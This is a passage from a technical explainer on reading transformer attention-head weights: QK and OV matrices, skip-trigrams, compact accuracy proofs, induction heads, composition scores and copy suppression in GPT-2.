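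Query-key normalization changes the reading more, because it rescales each query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. The score is then no longer a product of the two embeddings and a fixed matrix. For example, suppose the query is (1, 0) and the two keys are (3, 4) and (2, 0). The raw scores are 3 and 2, which favor the first key. After dividing by the keys' lengths, 5 and 2, the scores are 0.6 and 1, so the second key receives more attention. An exact table of scores can still be computed in the first layer, where each token's query and key have known lengths. In later layers, the lengths depend on the outputs of all earlier layers.

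### Joining the two tables

Together, the tables describe patterns of three tokens. The QK matrix links a destination to a source, and the OV matrix links the source to a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram and write it as "source ... destination, next", where the dots stand for any number of tokens.

To find examples, they picked a source token and listed the destinations with the largest QK entries and the next tokens with the largest OV entries. Much of what they found was copying, which the eigenvalue test in the previous section summarizes. The QK side restricts where copying happens, because the heads attend back to a token mainly from places where that token could plausibly come next. A copied word therefore tends to fit the word before it.

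Some of the patterns come from markup languages. If "lambda" has appeared earlier and the current token is a dollar sign with a backslash, one head makes "lambda" more likely to come next, which completes the LaTeX command for the Greek letter. Similarly, if "nbsp", the HTML code for a non-breaking space, has appeared earlier, it becomes more likely after the characters that open such a code. These patterns reflect how the tokenizer divides text. In LaTeX, for example, it separates the backslash from the command name that must follow.

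The tokenizer also explains a subtler kind of copying. It usually merges a space with the word after it, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, there is no space, and the same name becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in this case. At "R", they attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This copies the name, but it wouldn't show up on the diagonal of the OV matrix, because the head attends to one token and raises the logit of a different one.

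Other skip-trigrams reflect knowledge of the world. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text, the token "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling combinations into a search engine and looking at the completions.

Their lists of destinations call for some caution because each list ranks entries from one column of the QK matrix, and scores for different destinations are not directly comparable. A high rank is a reason to check the destination's whole row, or to run the model on an example, before concluding that the destination attends strongly to the source.

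### Errors that follow from the weights

The source, destination and next tokens in a head's patterns cannot vary independently, because the destination (present) token influences the head's output only through the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues compare the head to a function of the form f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) f_2(a, c), where a is the source token, b the destination and c the next token, so no factor depends on both b and c.

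Consider the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose that both "in" and "at" attend to "keep" with weight 0.5, and that the OV matrix adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" when a head gives "keep" its full attention. The head then makes the following additions:

| Present token | added to "mind" | added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| "at" | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

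Adding 2 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against any word the head doesn't affect by about 7.4. The head raises the odds of the incorrect "in bay" and "at mind" by this factor, as well as those of the correct "in mind" and "at bay". Changing the attention weights would not solve the problem. If "in" attended to "keep" with weight 0.8 and "at" with weight 0.2, the head would add 3.2 to both "mind" and "bay" after "in", and 0.8 to both after "at".

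One head's additions for a given source have rank one, since they are a column of attention weights times a row of OV entries. The desired table, with 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, has rank two, so one head can't produce it alone. Two heads could, with one connecting "in" to "mind" and the other connecting "at" to "bay". The direct path could also help by lowering "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", but it would do this in every text, including those without "keep".

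Elhage and colleagues report that such errors are very common in their models' expanded weights, though they selected the published examples to be interesting. They did not measure how much the errors worsen predictions, or whether they persist in larger models. The weights can explain strange predictions that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. Looking only for familiar phrases in the weights misses these errors, because the same entries that explain a correct prediction also imply incorrect ones.

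### Competition and redundancy

For a fixed attention pattern, a one-layer model can be treated as a list of skip-trigrams whose contributions add up. But the attention weight in each contribution depends on every token the head can see. Suppose a new token appears in the "keep" text, and its attention score from "in" is 3 higher than the score of "keep". The weight on "keep" falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the addition to "mind" falls from 2 to 0.2, even though the entries for "keep" and "mind" have not changed.

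This competition lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. For example, a text might start with "red" or "blue", followed by "up" or "down" and then a question mark. The answer is "yes" after "red up" and "blue down", and "no" after the other two combinations. A sum would have to give "yes" a positive total advantage over "no" in the first two cases and a negative one in the other two. But each pair of cases contains each of the four words once, so the two totals would be equal.

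Two heads can solve the task. If "blue" is present, one head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing for it. Otherwise, that head attends to the second word, raising "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The other head does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and with the answers reversed. Someone who looked up only "up ... ?, yes" in the tables would find it in one head and its opposite in the other, and could easily miss that the first word determines which head has an effect.

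Elhage and colleagues published longer lists of the largest entries alongside their selected examples, but even those lists cover a tiny fraction of the billions of entries in each matrix. They compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression, where every coefficient has a clear meaning but nobody can keep them all in mind.

Correlated parts can also substitute for one another, as in a regression, so a zero in one head's table doesn't rule out a pattern in the model. If two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the logits. The heads could add 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 6 and −2 to a logit with the same result, although each head's table would be different in each case. The direct path and a head that attends to the current token can also substitute for each other, since such a head adds another set of bigram scores.

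For the same reason, a large entry doesn't show that the model needs that head for a pattern. Finding out requires adding up the contributions of all the heads or removing several heads together. Elhage and colleagues mention this redundancy only briefly and don't estimate how common it is.

### Proving accuracy from the two tables

Examples can make a reading plausible without showing that it accounts for all of a model's behavior. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set a much stricter test by using readings of the QK and OV matrices to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

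Their main models receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has one attention layer with a single head, a stream of 32 coordinates, and no feed-forward network or normalization. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers can check any bound against the true accuracy.

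The expanded matrices suggest a simple algorithm, in which the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. In the QK matrix, the score hardly depends on the destination and rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the source number. Each number therefore receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent patterns in order of strength, the first pattern was roughly 620 times stronger than the next. In the OV matrix, the diagonal entries are on average about 22 higher than the others, so the head copies what it attends to. For some of the smallest numbers, up to about 6, the diagonal entry isn't the largest in its column, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

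A calculation with these average values shows why the reading is not yet a proof. For the input 3, 10, 12, 5, the head gives 92% of its attention to 12 and almost all the rest to 10, so copying puts "12" ahead of "10" by about 18. For the input 11, 11, 12, 11, the head gives only 53% of its attention to 12, and the lead of "12" over "11" shrinks to about 1.5. The direct path's entries typically have a size of around 2.5, which is negligible in the first case but could reverse the answer in the second. A proof has to rule out such a reversal for each input counted as correct.

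#### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation the program needs. For anything the interpretation leaves unexplained, the program must use the value that would lower the model's accuracy most.

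The longest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. A much shorter proof splits the logits into a direct path and a head term, and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.

This is enough because of how the softmax combines positions. Multiplying the correct answer's lead over a rival by the softmax denominator gives a sum with one term per position. Once the last number is fixed, each term depends only on the number at its position, apart from small effects of position, which the program handles by assuming the worst order. Replacing all the other smaller numbers with whichever of them has the lowest term cannot increase the sum. So if the model is right on these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original.

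To shorten the proof further, the program has to use the patterns in the tables. Attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on the destination, so the program can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst OV effect among them. It also bounds the direct path separately instead of combining it with every possible maximum.

| What the program does | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
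|---|---|---|
| runs every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| also groups small numbers and bounds parts separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| does the same with a simplified QK matrix | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| does the same with a simplified QK matrix and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The later proofs reduce the length by much less and lose far more percentage points, although the interpretation behind them seems almost perfect when one looks at the matrices.

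Much of the loss comes from minimizing parts separately. Suppose two terms depend on the same number, and either the first is 0 and the second is 10, or the first is 10 and the second is 0. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

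#### Small terms that do not cancel on paper

Parts of the model that hardly matter in practice can still greatly weaken a proof's guarantee. When the researchers simplified the direct path and bounded the remainder with singular values alone, the guarantee was about 0.0003%. A sharper method of bounding the same remainder raised it to 63%. The model and the interpretation were the same, so the difference came entirely from how much harm from the remainder the proof had to allow for.

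The problem grows when errors pass through several matrices. If 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 0.6, but it can reach 3.2, and a proof has to cover that worst case unless it can show why the signs don't line up. Multiplying such sums together widens the gap. Gross and colleagues found that the expanded QK matrix is close to a single pattern, with only a small error. But when they approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that such noise may often cancel for no reason that can be explained briefly.

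The OV matrix was an obstacle for a different reason. The expanded vocabulary table showed that the head copies, but not how 32 internal coordinates produce copying for 64 numbers. Without that explanation, the researchers' programs had to multiply the matrix out and check it.

The bounds still help show how good a reading is. Among proofs that replace the QK matrix with its strongest pattern, the guarantees were generally better for models in which that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may be wasteful.

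#### Later proofs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a feed-forward layer. Their models add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Attention is fixed at one half for each number, so there is no QK matrix to interpret, and the neurons are the hard part. Each neuron's input weights, expanded to tokens, form a wave over the numbers from 0 to 58, and so do its output weights. The neurons' waves are shifted by different amounts, and adding up their outputs approximates an integral that is largest at the correct answer. This account let the researchers bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running it on every pair of inputs.

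A proof can also separate explanations that other tests cannot distinguish. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 attention-free networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of such networks never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as testing every input. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out on inspection not to follow the proposed algorithm. Experiments that intervened on the networks had not exposed the gap in the earlier explanation, because they gave similar results on a network where that explanation could not hold.

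All of these models are tiny. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods still work only at small scale, as does using automatic verifiers to find the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses such verifiers, gives their capacity as its main limitation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtain formal bounds for pretrained language models, including GPT-2, but the bounds concern separately trained networks that imitate parts of the model, one layer at a time, and don't show whether a reading of a head's QK or OV matrix is correct.

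## When one head reads what another wrote

In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head reads both the raw embeddings and the outputs that first-layer heads have added to the stream. Those outputs carry information from earlier positions, so a table of token scores built from raw embeddings misses part of what determines where a second-layer head attends. Elhage and colleagues extended the expansion to include this part, again in attention-only models. They found that pairs of heads together repeat earlier text in a way that one layer cannot.

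### Expanding a second-layer score

After the first layer, the stream at position j is

x_j = W_E t_j + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_jk W_OV^h W_E t_k,

where h runs over the first-layer heads and k over the positions up to j. A second-layer head still computes the score x_i^T W_QK x_j, but both vectors are now sums. Multiplying them out gives four kinds of term, each with its own vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix:

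| The query comes from | The key comes from | Matrix of token scores |
|---|---|---|
| the embedding | the embedding | W_E^T W_QK W_E |
| the embedding | the output of head h | W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E |
| the output of head h | the embedding | W_E^T (W_OV^h)^T W_QK W_E |
| the output of head g | the output of head h | W_E^T (W_OV^g)^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E |

With 12 first-layer heads, each second-layer head has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 matrices. Only the first always compares the tokens at positions i and j. For example, if head h attends from j to an earlier position k, the matrix in the second row compares the token at i with the token at k.

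Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's output. In query composition the later head reads that output through W_Q, in key composition through W_K, and in value composition through W_V. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, and value composition changes what information it moves.

The matrix in the last row combines query and key composition. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* proves that when the same earlier head supplies both sides, this combined term, suitably normalized, is never larger than either one-sided term. In GPT-2 small, it never exceeded 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

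### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and copies the token that followed it. A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely instead on general statistics about which tokens follow the current one. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, induction heads help predict the later pieces of names that the tokenizer splits, such as "Dursley".

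The induction head has to attend to the token after the match, but that token's own embedding contains no information about the token before it. A first-layer head supplies this information by attending to the previous position and writing the preceding token's identity into the residual stream. The induction head then reads that identity through its keys.

A small example shows the steps. Take a vocabulary of "cat", "dog", "the" and a start marker, and a stream with eight coordinates. The embedding marks the token in the first four coordinates and leaves the others at zero. The first-layer head attends only to the previous position, and its OV matrix copies the first four coordinates into the last four. The second-layer head's score is 5 times the dot product of the destination's first four coordinates with the source's last four. At the end of "cat dog the cat", this gives:

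| Source token | Preceding token, as written by the first head | Score from the final "cat" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker (it has no predecessor) | 0 | 0.7% |
| "cat" | start marker | 0 | 0.7% |
| "dog" | "cat" | 5 | 97% |
| "the" | "dog" | 0 | 0.7% |
| "cat" | "the" | 0 | 0.7% |

The head attends to "dog", and if its OV matrix copies, it raises the logit of "dog".

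In this example, the ordinary expanded QK matrix, W_E^T W_QK W_E, is zero everywhere because raw embeddings are zero in the last four coordinates. Anyone reading only that matrix would conclude that the head spreads its attention evenly. The key-composition matrix, W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E, has 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it matches each token with itself.

Unlike the head in the example, trained induction heads attend to the start marker and write almost nothing when there is no match. Elhage and colleagues also report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match more than one preceding token. A model that stores position vectors in the stream, as GPT-2 does, could build induction heads by a different algorithm, so finding no key composition with a previous-token head doesn't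 rule out an induction head.

#### Checking the account

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which tokens usually follow each other are useless. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also checks its account of induction heads against the weights. If the account is right, the key-composition matrix should match tokens with themselves and the expanded OV matrix should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the paper plots one matrix's eigenvalue ratio against the other's, all the induction heads fall in the extreme corner where both are high.

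The researchers picked these heads for their large key composition, which doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues. Flipping the sign of every entry in the first head's W_O would make all the positive eigenvalues of the key-composition matrix negative without changing the matrix's magnitude. The selection also didn't require the OV matrices to copy. The eigenvalue ratio allows exceptions for individual tokens, but the random sequences help here because they test the heads on tokens nobody chose.

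### Virtual attention heads

Value composition shows up when we expand the logits. A second-layer head writes Σ_j A²_ij W_OV² x_j, where the superscript 2 marks its layer. Substituting the part of x_j that came from a first-layer head gives

Σ_k (Σ_j A²_ij A¹_jk) W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E t_k.

The sum in brackets is the entry in row i and column k of the matrix product A²A¹. The pair therefore acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹. Its attention weights still add up to one at each position. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If one attends to the start of the previous clause and the other to a clause's subject, the pair can fetch the subject of the previous clause.

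Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 virtual heads, 24 ordinary ones and a direct path. Each virtual head might be negligible while all of them together matter, so Elhage and colleagues measured their joint effect by running the model several times:

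1. They ran the model normally and recorded every attention weight, which they reused in all later runs.
2. They kept every head's output out of the stream, but saved it. This gives the loss of the direct path alone. The heads read only raw embeddings in this run, so their saved outputs contain no value composition.
3. They ran the model again and added the saved outputs in place of the heads' new ones. This gives the loss with the direct path and single heads, but without virtual heads.
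4. They repeated the last step with the outputs that the heads had newly computed in it, which brings the virtual heads back.

The drop in loss from the third run to the fourth, which measures what the virtual heads contribute, was small. The individual heads of the second layer accounted for most of what needed explaining. Because the attention weights stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't test query and key composition, so its result doesn't count against the induction heads' dependence on the previous-token head.

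Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models. An ordinary head uses a whole attention pattern and 64 coordinates, which is wasteful for a small task such as carrying forward whether a text is in the first or third person. They also often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this.

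### A score for composition, and its correction

To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues calculated one number for each pair. For key composition it is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Query composition uses the transpose of W_QK² instead, and value composition uses W_OV². They then subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored well below random matrices.

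In the example with "cat" and "dog", the key-composition score is 0.5 before this subtraction, and the query-composition score is 0. The later head reads exactly what the earlier one wrote, but the key score is below 1 because the heads communicate through four equally strong directions. *The Communication Map* proves that a score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one. Two heads that match perfectly in 64 equally strong directions would score only 0.125.

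The first published diagram of these scores showed a very simple model, in which the only significant composition was key composition between one first-layer head and several induction heads. It was wrong because of the reversed matrix products mentioned earlier. Consider

A = rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), B = rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

If B is the writer and A the reader, B writes only to the first coordinate and A reads only the second, so the product AB is zero and the correct score is 0. The reversed product BA has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its norm is 1 and it gives a score of 1, the highest possible. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue test would not reveal that the order was reversed.

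For key composition, the software should have computed the norm of W_Q²^T W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹. One of the products it used instead was W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹ W_Q²^T, which multiplies W_V¹ by W_Q²^T. This product is large only if the earlier head's values and the later head's queries also read the same directions. That should be true of an induction head, because it compares the current token with a token that the earlier head moved. So the faulty score was high for induction heads and filtered out other composition.

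The corrected diagram still shows strong key composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more composition than the original text describes, and the added links are consistent with the more elaborate induction heads seen elsewhere. The bug affected no other diagram, so the eigenvalue check and the ablation of virtual heads are unaffected.

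The squared norm of a product RW equals the trace of R^T R W W^T, because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. *The Communication Map* uses this shortcut to score every pair of components in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

### More layers and feed-forward networks

With frozen attention, a path from a token to the logits passes at each layer either through one of the 12 heads or straight along the stream. That gives 13 choices per layer, so two layers have 13² = 169 paths and 12 layers have 13^12, about 23 trillion. The 12-layer model has 9,504 virtual heads made of two ordinary heads and 380,160 made of three. There are too many paths for anyone to read a table for each one. The paths are also hard to rank by importance, because normalization rescales the stream by a different factor at each layer, so paths through different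 layers are scaled differently.

Feed-forward layers cause a more basic problem, because a neuron's output is not a sum of one part per path. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If the embedding contributes 2 to its input and an earlier head contributes −3, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. If the neuron processed the two contributions separately, it would output 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

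Expansion in terms of tokens still works on either side of the neuron. W_in W_E gives each token's direct effect on the neurons' inputs, W_in W_OV W_E gives a token's effect on those inputs through a head that attends to it, and W_U W_out gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. But a head in a later layer also reads the neurons' output, and no product of weight matrices expresses that part of its attention score in terms of tokens.

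Some circuits in full models still consist mainly of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, which are again built on key composition with a previous-token head.

### Composition scores in pretrained models

The composition score needs only the matrices of two heads, so it can be computed in a model of any depth. It is less clear whether the score identifies heads that work together. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These heads handle sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A mover head copies a name from the text, and inhibition heads use query composition to steer it away from the repeated name. The pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher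 than random heads.

This is partly because the score averages over directions. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, two randomly oriented heads with 64 equally strong directions each score about 0.036. If the heads match perfectly in one direction and are otherwise randomly oriented, the score rises only to about 0.039. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition signal passes through one or two directions, and that it stood out when they split the matrices into such directions. The same split revealed no dominant direction in the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, which seems natural, since those heads have to convey which of 50,257 tokens came before.

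Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score gives too much weight to a matrix's strongest directions. Their alternative ignores strength and measures only how much the space one head writes to overlaps with the space another reads from. In a two-layer attention-only model, this measure was high for both pairings of a previous-token head with the main induction head, while the composition score was high for only one.

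They then used each of five measures to rank all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, and checked how highly each ranking placed 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the task with "John" and "Mary". On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would get about 0.25, the composition score averaged 0.265 and their own measure 0.395. The composition score did best for keys, at 0.352. On average, though, it came last of the five in GPT-2 small and BLOOM-560M, and third in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The test is somewhat unfair to all five measures, because a highly ranked head without a known role may still take part in a real interaction that this task doesn't use.

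*The Communication Map* reaches a more favorable result with the original score, by comparing it with a suitable baseline. If the reading and writing directions are randomly oriented, the squared score averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. Untrained models sit at this level, and trained ones are far from it. The table gives the share of pairs more than two standard deviations above or below it:

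| Composition | GPT-2 small, above / below | Pythia-6.9B, above / below |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Query | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| Value | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

More than half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small beat chance for key composition, so beating chance is not a sign of a special connection. Scores for value composition are low in all seven models studied, although a minority of pairs score high. These results do not support the idea that virtual heads become generally important as models get larger.

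To find exceptional connections between heads, *The Communication Map* compares each one with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The strongest key-composition input to every induction head comes from the same previous-token head, which is consistent with the two-layer model.

Grouping the heads by these connections puts all five known induction heads in one group of 30. Replacing the outputs of the whole group with their averages reduced the model's ability to predict a repeated random sequence by 94.7%. The reduction was 60.8% for the five induction heads alone, and typically 1.9% for random groups matched for the number of heads in each layer. The group therefore includes other heads that matter for induction, which a search for induction heads had missed. Because the experiment removes whole heads,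 it doesn't show that information flows along any particular connection.

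## Which vector should stand for a token in a full-size model

A head in the tenth layer of a language model reads a vector to which nine earlier layers have added their outputs. The expanded OV matrix W_U W_OV W_E uses the token's raw embedding in place of that vector and leaves out normalization and biases. Researchers who study full-size models therefore still use this product, but with corrected versions of W_U and W_E.

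### Folding normalization into the weights

Before a component reads a stream vector x, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s(x), multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias β. Only the division depends on the input. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean and Γ the diagonal matrix of gains. For any weight matrix W that reads the result,

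W LayerNorm(x) = (W Γ C) x / s(x) + W β.

One can therefore replace W with W Γ C and add W β to the component's bias without changing the model's output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) used TransformerLens to rewrite GPT-2 small this way before reading its weights.

The division by s(x) can't be folded in. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (2, 0, −2) and (4, 0, −4). After division, a first-layer head receives the same vector for both, but the second token's column in the expanded OV matrix is twice as large. In later layers, s(x) also depends on what other components have added. If their additions make the residual stream vector three times as long, the token's embedding contributes only a third as much to the head's input.

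For the OV matrix, this matters only for comparisons between columns, because the division scales every entry in a column equally. In the QK matrix, each source token has its own scale, so leaving it out can change which source in a row has the highest score. McDougall and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every query and key input the same length before multiplying.

The normalization before the unembedding causes a similar problem, because its scale depends on the sum of all the components' outputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to approximate its effect on the output of single heads. They found that the methods were complicated and changed the results little, so they used unscaled dot products. Zhang and colleagues note that many analyses leave normalization out of their formulas.

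### Different matrices for reading and writing

In models that learn W_E and W_U separately, such as the Pythia family, the two matrices can use different directions for the same token. Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in both matrices together. They found that both matrices used some of these directions, while only one used others.

The raw embedding enters the residual stream and W_U produces the logits, so W_U W_OV W_E is the natural product for a head's output. The alternative, W_E^T W_OV W_E, compares what the head writes with the tokens' input vectors. In GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so the two products are equal until one folds the gains of the last LayerNorm into W_U.

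The choice is less obvious for the QK matrix. Both of its sides read from the residual stream, which suggests using W_E for both queries and keys. But late in the model, the stream at the query position also contains a partly formed prediction of the next token, which should lie along the directions that W_U reads. If we use only input embeddings as queries, a head that responds to the predicted token will seem to have no clear pattern.

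### Parts that are the same for every token

If all the embeddings have a component in common, every column of the expanded OV matrix contains the head's response to it. To remove this, one can subtract the mean embedding m from each token's embedding. (LayerNorm does something different, because it averages over the coordinates of a single vector.) A head that attends to tokens with embeddings e_j then writes

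Σ_j A_ij W_OV e_j = W_OV m + Σ_j A_ij W_OV (e_j − m),

since the attention weights add up to one. Normalization aside, the head adds W_OV m at every position, whatever it attends to. Only the second term depends on the choice of token, so subtracting the mean makes sense when one wants to know what attention changes. It can mislead about the total effect, as an example with two tokens shows:

| Next token | attends to "cat" | attends to "dog" | "cat", minus average | "dog", minus average |
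|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The head never favors "dog" over "cat", and attending to "dog" raises both logits equally. After subtraction, though, the head looks like a perfect copier.

On the key side of the QK matrix, subtracting the mean changes every entry in a row by the same amount, so it doesn't affect attention. On the query side, it removes any preference shared by all destinations for certain sources. This makes it easier to see what is particular to one destination, but the corrected scores no longer give the head's actual attention.

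Many models also have biases, which are learned vectors that a component adds after multiplying by a weight matrix. A bias b_V on the values makes the head write W_O b_V at every position, for the same reason that it always writes W_OV m. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* leaves such biases out of its tables, although the head outputs to which it compares them include the value bias. Biases b_Q and b_K on the queries and keys add three terms to an attention score:

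| Term | Depends on | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| x_i^T W_Q^T b_K | the destination | none, because it is constant within a row |
| b_Q^T W_K x_j | the source | raises or lowers a source for all destinations |
| b_Q^T b_K | neither | none |

Dropping the key bias is therefore always safe, but dropping the query bias is an approximation. For the head that McDougall and colleagues studied, including both biases made almost no difference. In feed-forward layers, one has to keep the biases before the nonlinear function. For example, a ReLU neuron with an input of 1 and a bias of −2 outputs 0, but without the bias it would output 1.

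### Letting the first layer process the token

These corrections all leave the raw embedding in place, and using it to stand for the token may be the largest error. Wang and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did well on their task except when the first was removed. McDougall and colleagues deleted the raw embedding from the stream right after the first feed-forward layer added its output, and the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

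The later layers evidently get a token's identity from somewhere other than its raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues suggest that sharing one matrix between input and output may change how GPT-2 learns some tasks. A shared vector has to represent a token as an input and also score it as a prediction, and the first feed-forward layer could supply a separate input representation.

They therefore replace W_E with an effective embedding, MLP_0(W_E). They pass each token's embedding through the first feed-forward layer, without attention, and use the output as that token's column. For GPT-2 small this takes about 240 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do quickly. The result is a matrix with one column per token, so one can compute diagonals, columns and eigenvalues as before.

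How exact the effective embedding is depends on the architecture. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the feed-forward network of a layer read the same input, so the first feed-forward output depends only on the current token. In GPT-2, the first feed-forward network also reads the first attention layer's output, which the effective embedding leaves out. The deletion experiment doesn't show that this omission is harmless, because it removed the raw embedding but kept the first attention layer's output. The effective embedding also leaves out what later layers add before the head reads the stream.

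### Name movers

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small handles the "John" and "Mary" sentences from the previous section, which should end with the name that has occurred only once. To find the important heads, they took one head at a time, replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" changed. Three heads, which they call name movers, contributed most to the lead, and two others, called negative name movers, reduced it.

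They then used the weights to test whether the name movers copy names in general. For a name token, they took the stream vector x after the first feed-forward layer and computed

W_U LayerNorm(W_OV x),

with the LayerNorm that precedes the unembedding. This gives the logits that the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the five highest logits. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, which gave 98%, against 12% for an average head.

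The vector x came from running the first layer on actual sentences. Unlike MLP_0(W_E), it contains the raw embedding, the position vector and whatever the first attention layer moved to the name. The score therefore depends on activations as well as weights, but it still leaves out everything between the first layer and the head.

On 500 of the task's sentences, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output pointed toward that name's row of W_U, with a correlation above 0.81. This supports the copying account for sentences like these, which all came from 15 templates.

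### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 (counting both from zero), on general text. They propose that it corrects a common mistake. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

They tested what the head writes with the product

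W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E).

For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts every vocabulary item once and the second counts common tokens many times, but they suggest that the OV reading holds in real text.

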